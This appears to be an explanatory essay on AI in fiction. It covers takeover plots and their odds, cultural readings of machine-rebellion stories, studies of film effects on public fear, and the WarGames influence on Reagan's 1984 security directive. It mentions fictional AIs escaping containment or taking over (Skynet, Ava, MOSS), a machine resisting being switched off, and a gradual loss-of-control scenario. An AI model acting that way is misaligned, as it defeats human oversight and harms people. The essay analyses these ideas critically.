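| A company builds a superintelligence | 80% |
| It pursues a goal that nobody wanted | 64% |
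| It escapes from its makers' control | 51% |
| A hero discovers its weakness | 41% |
| The hero exploits the weakness in time | 33% |

Every step is likely, but the whole plot has only one chance in three. The audience may well find it more convincing with each step, because each one explains how the story gets to its ending. Experts make this mistake too. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the break alone must be at least as likely as the break with an invasion.

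Which ending is more likely depends on the probability assigned to each step. With the numbers in the table, the machine escapes in 51% of cases, and the hero then defeats it in 33% and fails in 18%. An 80% chance for each of the last two steps is generous if the opponent is a superintelligence. If each had a 10% chance, the hero would win in about 0.5% of cases and fail in almost 51%. All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a viewer who wants to know whether people would win has to estimate the difficult steps separately. A smooth plot makes those steps easy to miss.

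### Can the bias favour doom?

Catastrophe also makes good drama. Bostrom advised people to put less trust in interesting, dramatic hypotheses, and a machine secretly plotting against its makers is one. A film in which a company finds a fault in its AI, fixes it and carries on selling the product would be about as dull as one in which humanity suddenly goes extinct. Almost two thirds of the films in Boyd's count contain a serious threat, which fits this objection. Sceptics have suspected that researchers and entrepreneurs like a disaster as much as screenwriters do. Prospect's review of Russell's first Reith Lecture said that disaster-mongering was "not confined to Hollywood", and gave warnings by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk as examples.

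Films may therefore exaggerate both how often AI becomes dangerous and how often people stop it when it does. These two distortions would have opposite effects on a viewer's estimate of the risk. In Boyd's list, 64% of films contain a serious threat and about 20% of those end in doom, which is 13% of all the films. A viewer who halved the first figure and doubled the second would get 32% and 40%, which still gives 13% overall. Viewers therefore can't work out from good-story bias alone whether to worry more or less about AI.

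Paul Christiano's first scenario, in which AI systems do well on every measurement while people gradually lose their influence, has no villain, no battle and no last-minute choice. It would be very hard to sell to a studio, which is a reason to suspect that people underrate it compared with a robot war.

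## What other fears do these stories express?

Many critics think that audiences watching machines rebel are also thinking about workers, companies, God or one another, and that their fear of a robot war has little to do with computers.

### Workers who rise

*R.U.R.* is the best test of the labour reading because Čapek built the comparison between robots and workers into the plot as well as the word "robot". In the first act, Helena arrives on behalf of a League of Humanity that wants to free the robots, and mistakes the factory's managers for robots. The rebels later address their manifesto to the robots of the world, much as Marx and Engels addressed the workers. *Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018) groups the play with Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), in which workers live underground beneath the rich, and connects both with the industrial conflicts of their time.

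On this reading, the fear is that of masters who know how they have treated their servants and expect revenge. This would explain why so many fictional machines are angry. Goode complains that people have also learned from such stories to think that technology can only serve us or enslave us.

The reading of these stories as being about exploited labour only partly fits Čapek's robots, because they are both exploited workers and the machines that take workers' jobs. They end up killing the unemployed along with the shareholders. They also want nothing until Dr Gall alters some of them, whereas human workers want wages and rest from the start. The play is partly a literal story about what happens to people when a manufactured worker costs less than a human one. The labour reading fits Butler and Forster even less well, because their machines have no grievance.

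### The company as a runaway machine

Ted Chiang, who wrote "Understand", thinks the thing to fear is the technology company. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with an example from Elon Musk, in which an AI told to pick strawberries keeps improving itself until it covers the whole Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang argued that so many technologists find this believable because they already work for companies that behave similarly. A start-up tries to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors, and it ignores the damage. Uber, for instance, wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang concluded that Silicon Valley had unconsciously created "a devil in their own image".

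Chiang also found it odd that a machine could solve problems no human can, yet never consider whether its plan was a good idea. He called the ability to question one's own plans "insight". He wrote that the people who run corporations have this ability, but the market does not reward them for using it.

Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies and superintelligences might both pursue one goal at the expense of everything else people value, but denied that this similarity is evidence against the danger. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he argued, yet nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. He added that anyone can find hidden motives, and offered the example that famous physicists draw money away from the arts, so perhaps Einstein was thinking of himself when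 he imagined stars that suck in everything around them. This kind of explanation also gets the history wrong, because Bostrom developed his argument at Oxford before technology billionaires took it up, and Wiener and Good had published their warnings and speculations by 1965.

Some of Alexander's readers protested that Chiang's real subject was capitalism. They had a point, but Chiang did write that the fears, though probably genuine, need not reflect a real threat. His only substantial argument for this was the one about insight, which is the weakest part of the essay. A strawberry-picking machine could examine its plan as carefully as anyone and still approve it, because it would judge the plan by the number of strawberries. Chiang's own account of corporations shows how this can happen, since a company can go on causing harm that its managers see. If anything, the comparison makes the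 machine more believable. Charles Stross, the author of *Accelerando*, used the comparison this way in a talk the same winter, when he called corporations slow AIs and looked to their history for clues about actual AI.

Chiang has since argued against the intelligence explosion directly. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes his view that it becomes less plausible the more one examines its assumptions, and his remark that most fears about technology are really fears about "how capitalism will use technology". In a 2023 essay recommended in Schneier's *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), Chiang asked how to keep AI from becoming another McKinsey, the consulting firm, and helping companies cut costs in ways that make people's lives worse. In this scenario the machine does exactly what its owner wants, so solving the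 alignment problem for the owner would not help the people who lose their jobs.

### Judgment Day and the rapture

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared predictions about AI with scripture in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). In Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world, God overthrows the oppressors, creates a perfect new world and raises the righteous in purified bodies. Geraci found a similar pattern in popular science books by Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, where people escape their failing bodies into machines and intelligence then spreads across the universe. Moravec calls this spread a "Mind Fire".

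Geraci drew mostly on optimists, and the comparison to religious apocalypse works less well for people who expect a disaster. Believers in a religious apocalypse expect justice to win in the end. Bostrom doesn't promise this, and he calls for research that might make the catastrophe less likely.

Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* calls the singularity "the rapture for nerds", referring to some Christians' belief that God will lift the faithful to heaven. Its best evidence is that writers skip over how machines become intelligent. In Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), the first self-aware computer system grows from a scrap of security software that the government forgot to delete, which Vinge explains in a few paragraphs at the end. Colossus and Skynet also become intelligent offstage. The article criticizes real forecasters for the same omission. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon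 predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected human-level AI within three to eight years. The article concludes that anyone who trusts in a leap nobody can explain is relying on faith.

Missed deadlines are a good reason to distrust predicted dates, but they are weak evidence that something will never happen, and the article doesn't claim that it won't. Its other main argument, taken from the writer Ramez Naam, is that engineers were only building better specialised systems. This is out of date, as is the BBC's reassurance about narrow tasks. *AI 2027* also describes the missing step, and its forecasters have compared their account with real events, which people don't usually do with an article of faith.

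*Eschatological Technophobia* (2024), an essay by a philosopher at Texas A&M University, argues that film audiences fear being judged by machines even more than losing control. Eschatology is the study of the last things, including the Day of Judgment. The machines have known people first as masters and then as inferiors, much as grown children know their parents, and audiences suspect that the machines would find humanity guilty. The second *Terminator* film has "Judgment Day" in its title. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), even the friendly AI, Vision, agrees that humanity is doomed. A hero usually earns humanity a reprieve through courage or self-sacrifice.

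The essay finds another fear beneath this one, that superior minds would not notice people at all. If they sentenced humanity to death, that would at least prove that it mattered to them. AI researchers describe a similar indifference, and the essay compares people to animals that wander into a garden and have to be moved.

But the essay defines the fear of judgment as irrational at the outset instead of showing that it is. Skynet is also an awkward example, because the essay admits that people in the films have done nothing to deserve extermination. It attributes their supposed guilt to the narcissism of anyone who thinks human sins are that important, so the theory counts the machine's verdict as support whether or not people deserve it. The essay also assumes that a truly independent machine would have shed its makers' flaws "by definition", but according to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis,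 a machine could become very intelligent and keep whatever goal it started with.

### Four hopes and four fears

While at the University of Cambridge, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about AI and sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear.

| Hope | Fear | Film | How one leads to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Inhumanity | *Transcendence* (2014) | A dying man survives as an upload, but his friends doubt that it is still him |
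| Ease | Obsolescence | *WALL-E* (2008) | Robots do all the work, and people have grown too weak to walk |
| Gratification | Alienation | *Her* (2013) | A lonely man finds a perfect companion and loses her to other machines |
| Dominance | Uprising | *The Terminator* (1984) | A computer built to defeat enemies attacks everyone |

The pairs of hopes and fears are unstable because whatever fulfils the hope also makes the fear possible. A weapon has to be powerful to protect its owner, but that power makes it dangerous if the owner loses control of it. In a summary of a lecture, Dihal explained that people's hopes for AI require machines with humanlike qualities, which would also let the machines refuse.

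*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, tested these pairs of hopes and fears in a survey of 1,078 people in Britain. The survey presented the eight ideas separately, without saying which were meant as hopes. Only ease and immortality caused more excitement than concern. When asked about an AI that might become "the perfect friend", 30% were concerned and 11% excited. For smarter weapons, the figures were 34% and 17%. Cave and colleagues took this as a sign that people notice the fear that accompanies the hope. That is plausible for the perfect friend, but people can dislike smarter weapons without expecting them to rebel.

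The four pairs distinguish between wishes more clearly than between dangers. In the survey, "uprising" meant only that computers might become more powerful than people, so the term covers dangers as different as AM's hatred, Skynet's self-defence and Bostrom's paper-clip machine. Dihal's explanation also fits the paper-clip machine poorly, because the machine never refuses its task.

### Race and gender

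Most of these machines look or sound white. *The Whiteness of AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2020) gives the Terminator, the artificial humans of *Blade Runner* (1982) and Ava in *Ex Machina* as examples, and notes that white actors voiced HAL and Samantha. People assign race to machines. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers coloured pictures of a small robot to match human skin tones. Between 53% and 70% of participants gave the robot the race its colour suggested, and at most 20% answered that race did not apply.

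Cave and Dihal argue that Western culture has long associated intelligence, professional work and power with white people, so when white audiences imagine beings that surpass them, they imagine superior versions of themselves. Even *Blade Runner*, which borrows the plot of a slave revolt, has white rebels. Cave and Dihal see a wish in these stories as well as a fear, because white robot servants would give their owners a life of leisure without the women of colour who now do much of the housework.

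Cave and Dihal argue that Hollywood's casting of white actors in most leading roles does not fully explain the whiteness of its machines, because it often made aliens look foreign, as with Ming the Merciless, the East Asian-looking villain of *Flash Gordon*. This is suggestive, but they chose the examples, and a count of robots, aliens and human characters across a large sample of films would be more convincing. Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) objected that AI is essentially the automation of mathematics and logic, which is true of the software but does not answer a claim about how people picture AI.

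Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, asked for more attention to how race combines with gender. In *Ex Machina*, for example, Nathan also keeps Kyoko, a robot who looks Japanese, serves his dinner and never speaks. Cave and Dihal replied in *Race and AI* that portrayals can be varied without being diverse, since white-looking machines get a wide range of roles while other machines get a few stereotyped ones. Kyoko's role is one of these stereotypes, but Maeve, who leads a robot revolt in the television series *Westworld* and is played by the Black British actress Thandiwe Newton, is an exception.

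Goode traces the female robot to Villiers de l'Isle-Adam's novel *Tomorrow's Eve* (1886), in which Thomas Edison builds a copy of his friend's fiancée without her troublesome personality. In *Ex Machina*, Nathan similarly designs Ava to suit Caleb's taste in pornography. Such stories express a man's fear that the woman he designed to suit him will have plans of her own. Goode reads Ava's escape as a story of female self-empowerment. An AI safety researcher would call it a containment failure, and both descriptions fit the film. The gender reading is less useful for Colossus or Skynet, which were not designed to please men.

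### Is the fear Western?

Most of this research concerns stories in English. Cave and Dihal took their four pairs from such stories, and the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* covers only the English-speaking West. The research is therefore little evidence that the West fears intelligent machines while East Asia welcomes them.

Japan is the usual example. Its best-known fictional robot, Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy, is a child who protects people. Geraci suggested in 2006 that Shinto and Buddhism make it easier to accept robots as companions, because they allow for something sacred in objects as well as people. Bing Song, who writes on Chinese philosophy and technology, has made a related argument about China, whose main traditions do not place humans so far above the rest of nature. Cave and colleagues report that people in Japan and South Korea are much more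 positive about AI as a friend.

These stories do not fit the contrast. In the *Future* volume of Tezuka's manga *Phoenix* (1967–68), people live in underground cities and obey the computers that govern them. Two of the computers disagree, and the nuclear war that follows destroys every city. Tezuka drew this within two years of *Colossus* being published. In the Chinese blockbuster *The Wandering Earth* (2019), a space station's computer, MOSS, decides to abandon the Earth to save what it can of civilisation, and an astronaut has to set fire to it. The 2023 prequel hints that MOSS has been arranging humanity's disasters for decades. In the Tamil film *Enthiran* (2010), a scientist gives his robot emotions. It falls in love with his girlfriend and, after a rival tampers with it, builds an army of copies of itself.

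Western writers have also imagined friendly machines. The Spectator's *The balance of power between humans and machines* contrasts Skynet with the Minds in Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks's *Culture* books. The Minds are superintelligent machines that do all the productive work, leaving people free for art and extreme sports.

Surveys do not show a simple divide either. In a 2007 paper, the robotics researcher Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues surveyed volunteers in seven countries and found that the Japanese were not especially positive about robots and the Americans were the least negative. The volunteers were not representative of their countries, so the result only casts doubt on the stereotype. Bode (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, points out that most research on opinion about AI weapons looks at a single country, often a Western one,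 and that little is known about how AI stories affect different publics. A few famous works cannot show how common the fear is in Japan, China or India, but they do show that writers without a Christian or Silicon Valley upbringing can imagine a machine taking over.

### Where a fear comes from and whether it is true

Superintelligence could be dangerous even if one of these critics is right and people fear it because they feel guilty about their servants or miss God. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to judge a belief by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier dismissed the whole debate about AI risk on the grounds that "it is really about religion". He may have been right about some people's motives, but whether a machine with a badly specified goal would resist being switched off depends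 on how the machine works. Alexander made the same point about global warming. Carbon dioxide warms the planet even though some of the Hollywood celebrities who campaign against global warming have behaved terribly.

The origin of a belief matters when the only evidence for it is that many people hold it. Suppose a woman puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and the critics convince her that people would be 95% likely to tell stories about rebellious machines whether or not the danger was real, because such stories are also about bosses, servants and God. The stories should then leave her estimate at 10%. The critics have given her a good reason not to count *The Terminator* as evidence, but no reason to lower her estimate. Szollosy takes a similarly moderate position in *Living machines in our cultural imagination*. He considers public ideas about robots hopelessly misinformed, but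 thinks the anxieties behind them deserve more than a factual correction.

Believers in the danger are wrong to treat the fear's long history as evidence for it. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) begins with the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus has golden handmaidens who can think and speak. In the *Liezi*, an ancient Chinese text, a craftsman shows a king an artificial man who sings, dances and winks at the king's concubines. The king is ready to execute the craftsman until the craftsman takes the figure apart to prove it is artificial. People also dreaded comets as omens for thousands of years, and they were wrong. Astronomers now watch for comets that might hit the Earth because they can calculate orbits and have seen craters, not because their ancestors were afraid.

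Fiction can still help people examine such a fear. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) suggests that stories let the public reason about frightening scenarios, dismiss the unfounded ones, and consider some that first seemed far-fetched. This does little good if each side only explains why the other holds its view instead of addressing its arguments. Some believers attribute all scepticism to denial or a salary from an AI company. But a sceptic who owns shares in such a company may still be right that research gets harder faster than machines get better at it.

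## Do these stories change what the public believes about AI?

Many people assume that films have made the public afraid of AI. Reynolds (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, writes that the *Terminator* series has helped shape public perceptions of AI for almost 40 years. ICDS (2018), an Estonian think tank, quotes the military analyst Paul Scharre, who wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if James Cameron had not made the films.

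Such remarks are more confident than the evidence justifies. Most studies are about robots, and hardly any are about superintelligence. Very few are experiments that randomly assign who sees a film. Random assignment makes the two groups alike in other ways, so a later difference in their opinions probably comes from the film.

### Experiments with films and reminders of films

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 56 students one of two science fiction films from 2012. Twenty-nine saw *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia who befriends his care robot. The other 27 saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. The students answered questions about care robots straight after the film, and again online about 16 days later.

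Students who had seen the robot film had a much clearer idea of what a care robot could do, by a full point on a five-point scale. But they were only 0.16 points more willing to use one, which could easily be chance. The differences had barely changed 16 days later. With so few students, the true effect on willingness could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two thirds, so the experiment does not rule out an effect.

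Appel and colleagues also reported an indirect effect. The film gave students a clearer idea of care robots, students with a clearer idea found such robots more compatible with their own principles, and students who found them more compatible were more willing to use one. But the researchers randomized only who saw the film. The later steps are correlations, and students who already liked robots may have scored higher on all these questions.

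The robot in the film is friendly, and the researchers accept that a story about dangerous technology might have had the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment by Martina Mara and Markus Appel, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read an information leaflet did. Neither experiment tested whether a frightening story makes people more afraid.

The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young came closer to that question in an experiment published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition to them, and Carpenter had found the same in an earlier survey. To bring fictional robots to mind, the survey began by asking half the sample which science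 fiction films and series they had seen, while the other half answered those questions at the end. The order made no significant difference overall.

Carpenter and Young report in Good Authority that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially when they were asked about films before weapons. They concluded that most Americans dislike these weapons for reasons other than science fiction. Only a few people mentioned it when they explained their views in their own words.

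Reading a list of film titles is a weak substitute for watching a film, however. The list can remind people of *The Terminator*, but it can't show how the film affected them when they first saw it. If most Americans already think of the Terminator whenever they hear about armed robots, a reminder wouldn't change their views, even if the film once did.

### What viewers of robot films think

Surveys can cover many more films than an experiment can, but they only show correlations between viewing habits and opinions. For *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (2011), Riek, Adams and Robinson asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and measured their negative attitudes towards robots. They recruited 132 of the participants at a London screening of *Blade Runner* and the rest online.

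People who had seen more of the films had more favourable attitudes. The correlation between the number of films seen and negative attitudes was −0.28, so the number of films accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes. Only *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*, which have likeable robots, had significant individual links with attitudes, and each link was small. *The Terminator* and *2001* had no significant link. Riek and colleagues pointed out that people who enjoy science fiction are probably already interested in technology.

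A Polish survey shows a similar pattern for AI. *Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (Bieńko, Cegliński and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews by the polling company Ipsos with a representative sample of 1,008 Poles in May 2023. About 30% said they learned about AI from science fiction films and series. Of these, 24% had a negative attitude to AI, compared with 33% of the whole sample, which implies about 37% of everyone else. Education may explain part of this difference, because more educated people were more likely to name films as a source and also tended to have a better opinion of AI. In the whole sample, 47% were concerned that AI would become independent of humans.

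People who remembered more threatening robots, however, tended to agree more with ideas from science fiction about robots. Horstmann and Krämer (2019), in *Great Expectations?*, asked 433 people online which of 25 robot characters they remembered and how far they agreed with 12 statements based on common science fiction plots, such as that robots will try to free themselves from humans. Agreement was about 0.08 points higher on a five-point scale for each threatening robot a person remembered. Someone who remembered all nine, including HAL and the Terminator, would score about 0.7 points higher than someone who remembered none.

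Knowledge of threatening robots did not predict general anxiety about humanoid robots, though, and all the factors together explained only about 5% of the differences in negative expectations. Film fans may also have agreed with some statements because they recognised the plots. The result is compatible with that of Riek and colleagues, since people can like robots in general and still think a revolt is possible.

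Duan, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024), in *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, reviewed the literature and concluded that negative portrayals "significantly increase fear and anxiety towards AI". That claim is much stronger than their evidence supports. They mention nine studies in their abstract and eight in their results section, and none of them randomly assigned people to watch or read fiction. One study tallied how newspapers portrayed the Go program AlphaGo, which can't show what readers thought.

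The review also includes a survey by Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Lee, who found that people who watched science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. The correlation of 0.06 is statistically significant with almost 1,500 respondents, but science fiction viewing accounts for less than half of 1% of the differences in fear.

Science fiction may also make people more supportive of a technology. In *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, Brewer and Cuddy (2025) surveyed 1,015 Americans about uploading minds to computers and terraforming (making other planets habitable). They divided viewers into four levels by how often they watched science fiction. Each step up was associated with 0.31 points more support for uploading on a scale from 0 to 4, so people who watched nearly every day scored almost a point higher than those who rarely did. Heavier viewers were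 not significantly more likely to expect anyone to develop mind uploading.

These figures adjust for age, education, income and several other differences between people, but not for general enthusiasm for technology. They would make sense even if many of the stories were frightening. Brewer and Cuddy mention the 1992 horror film *The Lawnmower Man*, which helped generate enthusiasm for virtual reality. Uploading is closer to superintelligence than a care robot is, but people can support it without having any opinion about an AI takeover.

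### Disasters are easier to describe

Films might affect what people can picture without changing what they expect. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or engineering. They interviewed half in 2021–22, before ChatGPT appeared, and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

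The bad futures were vivid and often came from films. One student answered, "Like the Matrix!" The good futures were vaguer and closer to the present, with better healthcare or robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "imagination gap". They worry that people who cannot describe a good future will find it harder to work towards one.

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of them referred to it anyway. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

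Few of them treated the films as forecasts. Most thought the stories contained some truth but exaggerated it, and placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed so one-sided. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss real dangers because those dangers resemble a film. Opponents of the *Terminator* comparison share this worry.

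The interviews cannot show that films caused the gap. Disasters may be easier to describe because they come with conflict and a plot, as Bostrom's idea of good-story bias suggests, so people who had never seen a film might show the same gap. The students also come from one city and are not a representative sample. Their answers are better evidence of how people use films in conversation than of how much films change their beliefs.

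### Headlines about catastrophe

Critics often argue that warnings about superintelligence draw attention away from the harm AI does now. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* raised the same concern about popular stories. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the argument with news headlines instead of fiction.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ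 in content but not in style.

The catastrophic headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points, but this was not significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The only real hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after the correction. In the third experiment, which had more participants, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. People in every group thought AI more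 likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, treats the result as a refutation of the distraction argument. It objects to Hoes's description of existential risk as "sci-fi doom", but adds that any bias she had would have worked against the finding. The experiments are good evidence that reading about one danger does not make people forget another. But participants could rate both dangers highly, so the experiments do not show what happens when the two compete for a newspaper's front page or a regulator's limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about funding and regulators' attention.

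A film could have a weaker effect than these headlines, because viewers know it is made up. Appel and colleagues describe research by David Rapp in which people used information from a fantastical story to answer questions about the real world, but less often than information from a realistic one. Or a film could have a stronger effect, because it holds people's attention for two hours. The Zurich results don't show which is true.

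Campaigners have found that warning of extinction is a poor way to win support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the advocacy group Seismic Foundation, tested messages about AI and concluded that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They think people find extinction hard to relate to their own lives and avoid thinking about death.

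### Why it is hard to prove that films cause fear

Viewers choose their films, so watching films about AI can correlate with fear of AI even if the films have no effect. Suppose that 300 people in a town of 1,000 are technology enthusiasts, of whom 20% fear AI and 80% watch robot films. Of the other 700, 50% fear AI and 30% watch robot films. Within each group, viewers and non-viewers are equally likely to fear AI. The town then has 450 viewers, of whom 34% fear AI, and 550 non-viewers, of whom 47% do. Robot films appear to reduce fear, although in this example they have no effect. If people who fear AI were more likely to watch robot films, the films would appear to cause fear.

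It is also hard to find people the stories have not reached. The Budapest student who had never seen *The Terminator* knew the plot anyway, but would count as a non-viewer in a survey. If films have influenced viewers and non-viewers alike, comparing the two groups will miss most of the effect.

The effects may also fade, and Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions only once. Appel and colleagues saw almost no fading after 16 days, and an earlier experiment by Appel and Tobias Richter found that the influence of a fictional story grew over two weeks. But *The Terminator* is supposed to have shaped opinion over decades, and people may remember what a care robot does for longer than they stay frightened by a film.

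Real events also change people's minds. *M3GAN* opened in American cinemas in January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so a rise in fear that spring could have come from either, both or neither. The students whom Vicsek and Pinter interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and more on their own experience. Küster reports in *I saw it on YouTube* that videos of real advanced robots, mostly from Boston Dynamics, influenced how 160 participants felt about future AI.

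### A study that would settle it

A better experiment would randomly assign people to films about hostile AI, films about friendly AI, or equally gripping films without AI. Brewer and Cuddy also recommend comparing benign with menacing portrayals. The experiment would need several films of each kind, because *Ex Machina* and *The Terminator* might have different effects. Some participants could watch a documentary with similar information, to separate the effect of the story from the effect of the facts.

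The researchers would ask about opinions before the film, right after it, and again six months or a year later. They would need separate questions about disliking robots, expecting an AI takeover, worrying about present harms and supporting regulation, since a film might change one of these and not the others. Events such as the release of a new AI model would reach all the groups alike, so those events could not explain a difference between the groups.

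The study would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, each group needs roughly 16/*d*² people. Appel and colleagues had about 28 students per group, so they could reliably detect only differences of at least about three quarters of a standard deviation. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations requires 400 people per group, and detecting one as small as the correlation Liang and Lee found requires about 1,100.

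People who watch a film because a researcher asked them to may react differently from people who bought a ticket. Researchers could reduce this problem by holding a lottery for free cinema tickets. Suppose 60% of the winners and 20% of the losers see the film, and fear of AI ends up 2 percentage points higher among the winners. If winning affects opinions only by getting people to see the film, dividing 2 by the 40-point difference in attendance (2/0.4) shows that the film raised fear by 5 percentage points among those who went because they had won.

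Opinions about superintelligence are hard to interpret because nobody has encountered one. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) think doubts about validity have discouraged many scientists from running experiments on future technologies. They suggest limiting which technologies such experiments cover and using more immersive methods, so that participants respond to something closer to an experience than a questionnaire item.

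Even a perfect experiment with adults would measure only how one more film affects people who have seen such stories all their lives. To learn how the first stories affect beliefs, researchers would have to follow children from before they had heard of killer robots, and record what they watch and how their views of AI change.

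## Have these stories influenced governments and AI laboratories?

A film can affect policy without changing public opinion if the right person watches it. It is easy to establish that a president saw a film or that the head of a laboratory likes a novel, but much harder to show that either made a different decision because of it. Only one case comes close to showing this.

### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

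In John Badham's film *WarGames* (1983), a drill reveals that many missile officers will not turn their launch keys, so the military hands the job to WOPR, a computer that constantly simulates nuclear war. David, a Seattle teenager looking for new computer games, has his machine dial telephone numbers to find other computers. He reaches WOPR by accident and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. WOPR cannot tell the game from reality. It shows the generals a false Soviet attack, then tries to work out the launch codes itself. David and WOPR's designer make it play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It then tries all its war plans, finds that none of them has a winner either, and gives up.

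President Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened, and the Reagan Library lists the screening. Lawrence Lasker, who wrote the film with Walter Parkes, had known the Reagans since childhood as guests of his parents. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, he recalls arranging the screening through Nancy Reagan's office.

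The journalist Kaplan (2016) reports in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* that the following Wednesday, at a meeting about nuclear arms talks, Reagan put down his notes and described the film's plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's highest-ranking officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey answered that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Memos and studies followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed the White House directive *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It required agencies to secure every system that handled classified information, and to protect other sensitive systems in proportion to the threat. It put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications,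 in charge of the work.

Other witnesses confirm that Reagan retold the plot. The Los Angeles Times' *The Reagan Presidency* (1991) describes his face lighting up as he told several congressmen about the boy who "had tied into NORAD", the air defence command. It dates the meeting to two days after the screening, whereas Kaplan says four, and does not mention the question to Vessey. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at Camp David, remembers Nancy Reagan asking almost the same question when the film ended. The president's doctor replied that it could happen because he had done it himself, meaning that he had once used the ring from a drinks can to work a payphone, as David does. Kaplan, who used interviews and documents from the Reagan Library, is the main source for the exchange with Vessey. When even Parkes spoke to The Christian Science Monitor for *Screenwriter Walter Parkes on how fiction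 can inspire change* (2016), he had only recently heard that his film led to the directive.

An early draft shows part of what happened in the 15 months between the question and the directive. According to a cover note to the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a member of the National Security Council's staff had brought together a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August 1983, 12 weeks after the screening, and worked from a draft by the NSA. Including computers significantly changed the directive's scope, according to the note.

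The timing and the new emphasis on computers both fit Kaplan's account. But neither the note nor the draft mentions the film, and the government had other reasons to act. According to the final directive, the distinction between telecommunications and computing was disappearing. That August, the press reported that a group of young people from Milwaukee had broken into computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. A House subcommittee also studied computer security, and GAO, the congressional auditor, cited its April 1984 report in testimony. The film probably made the president take an interest sooner, but it is much less certain whether the NSA would have got a similar directive signed without it.

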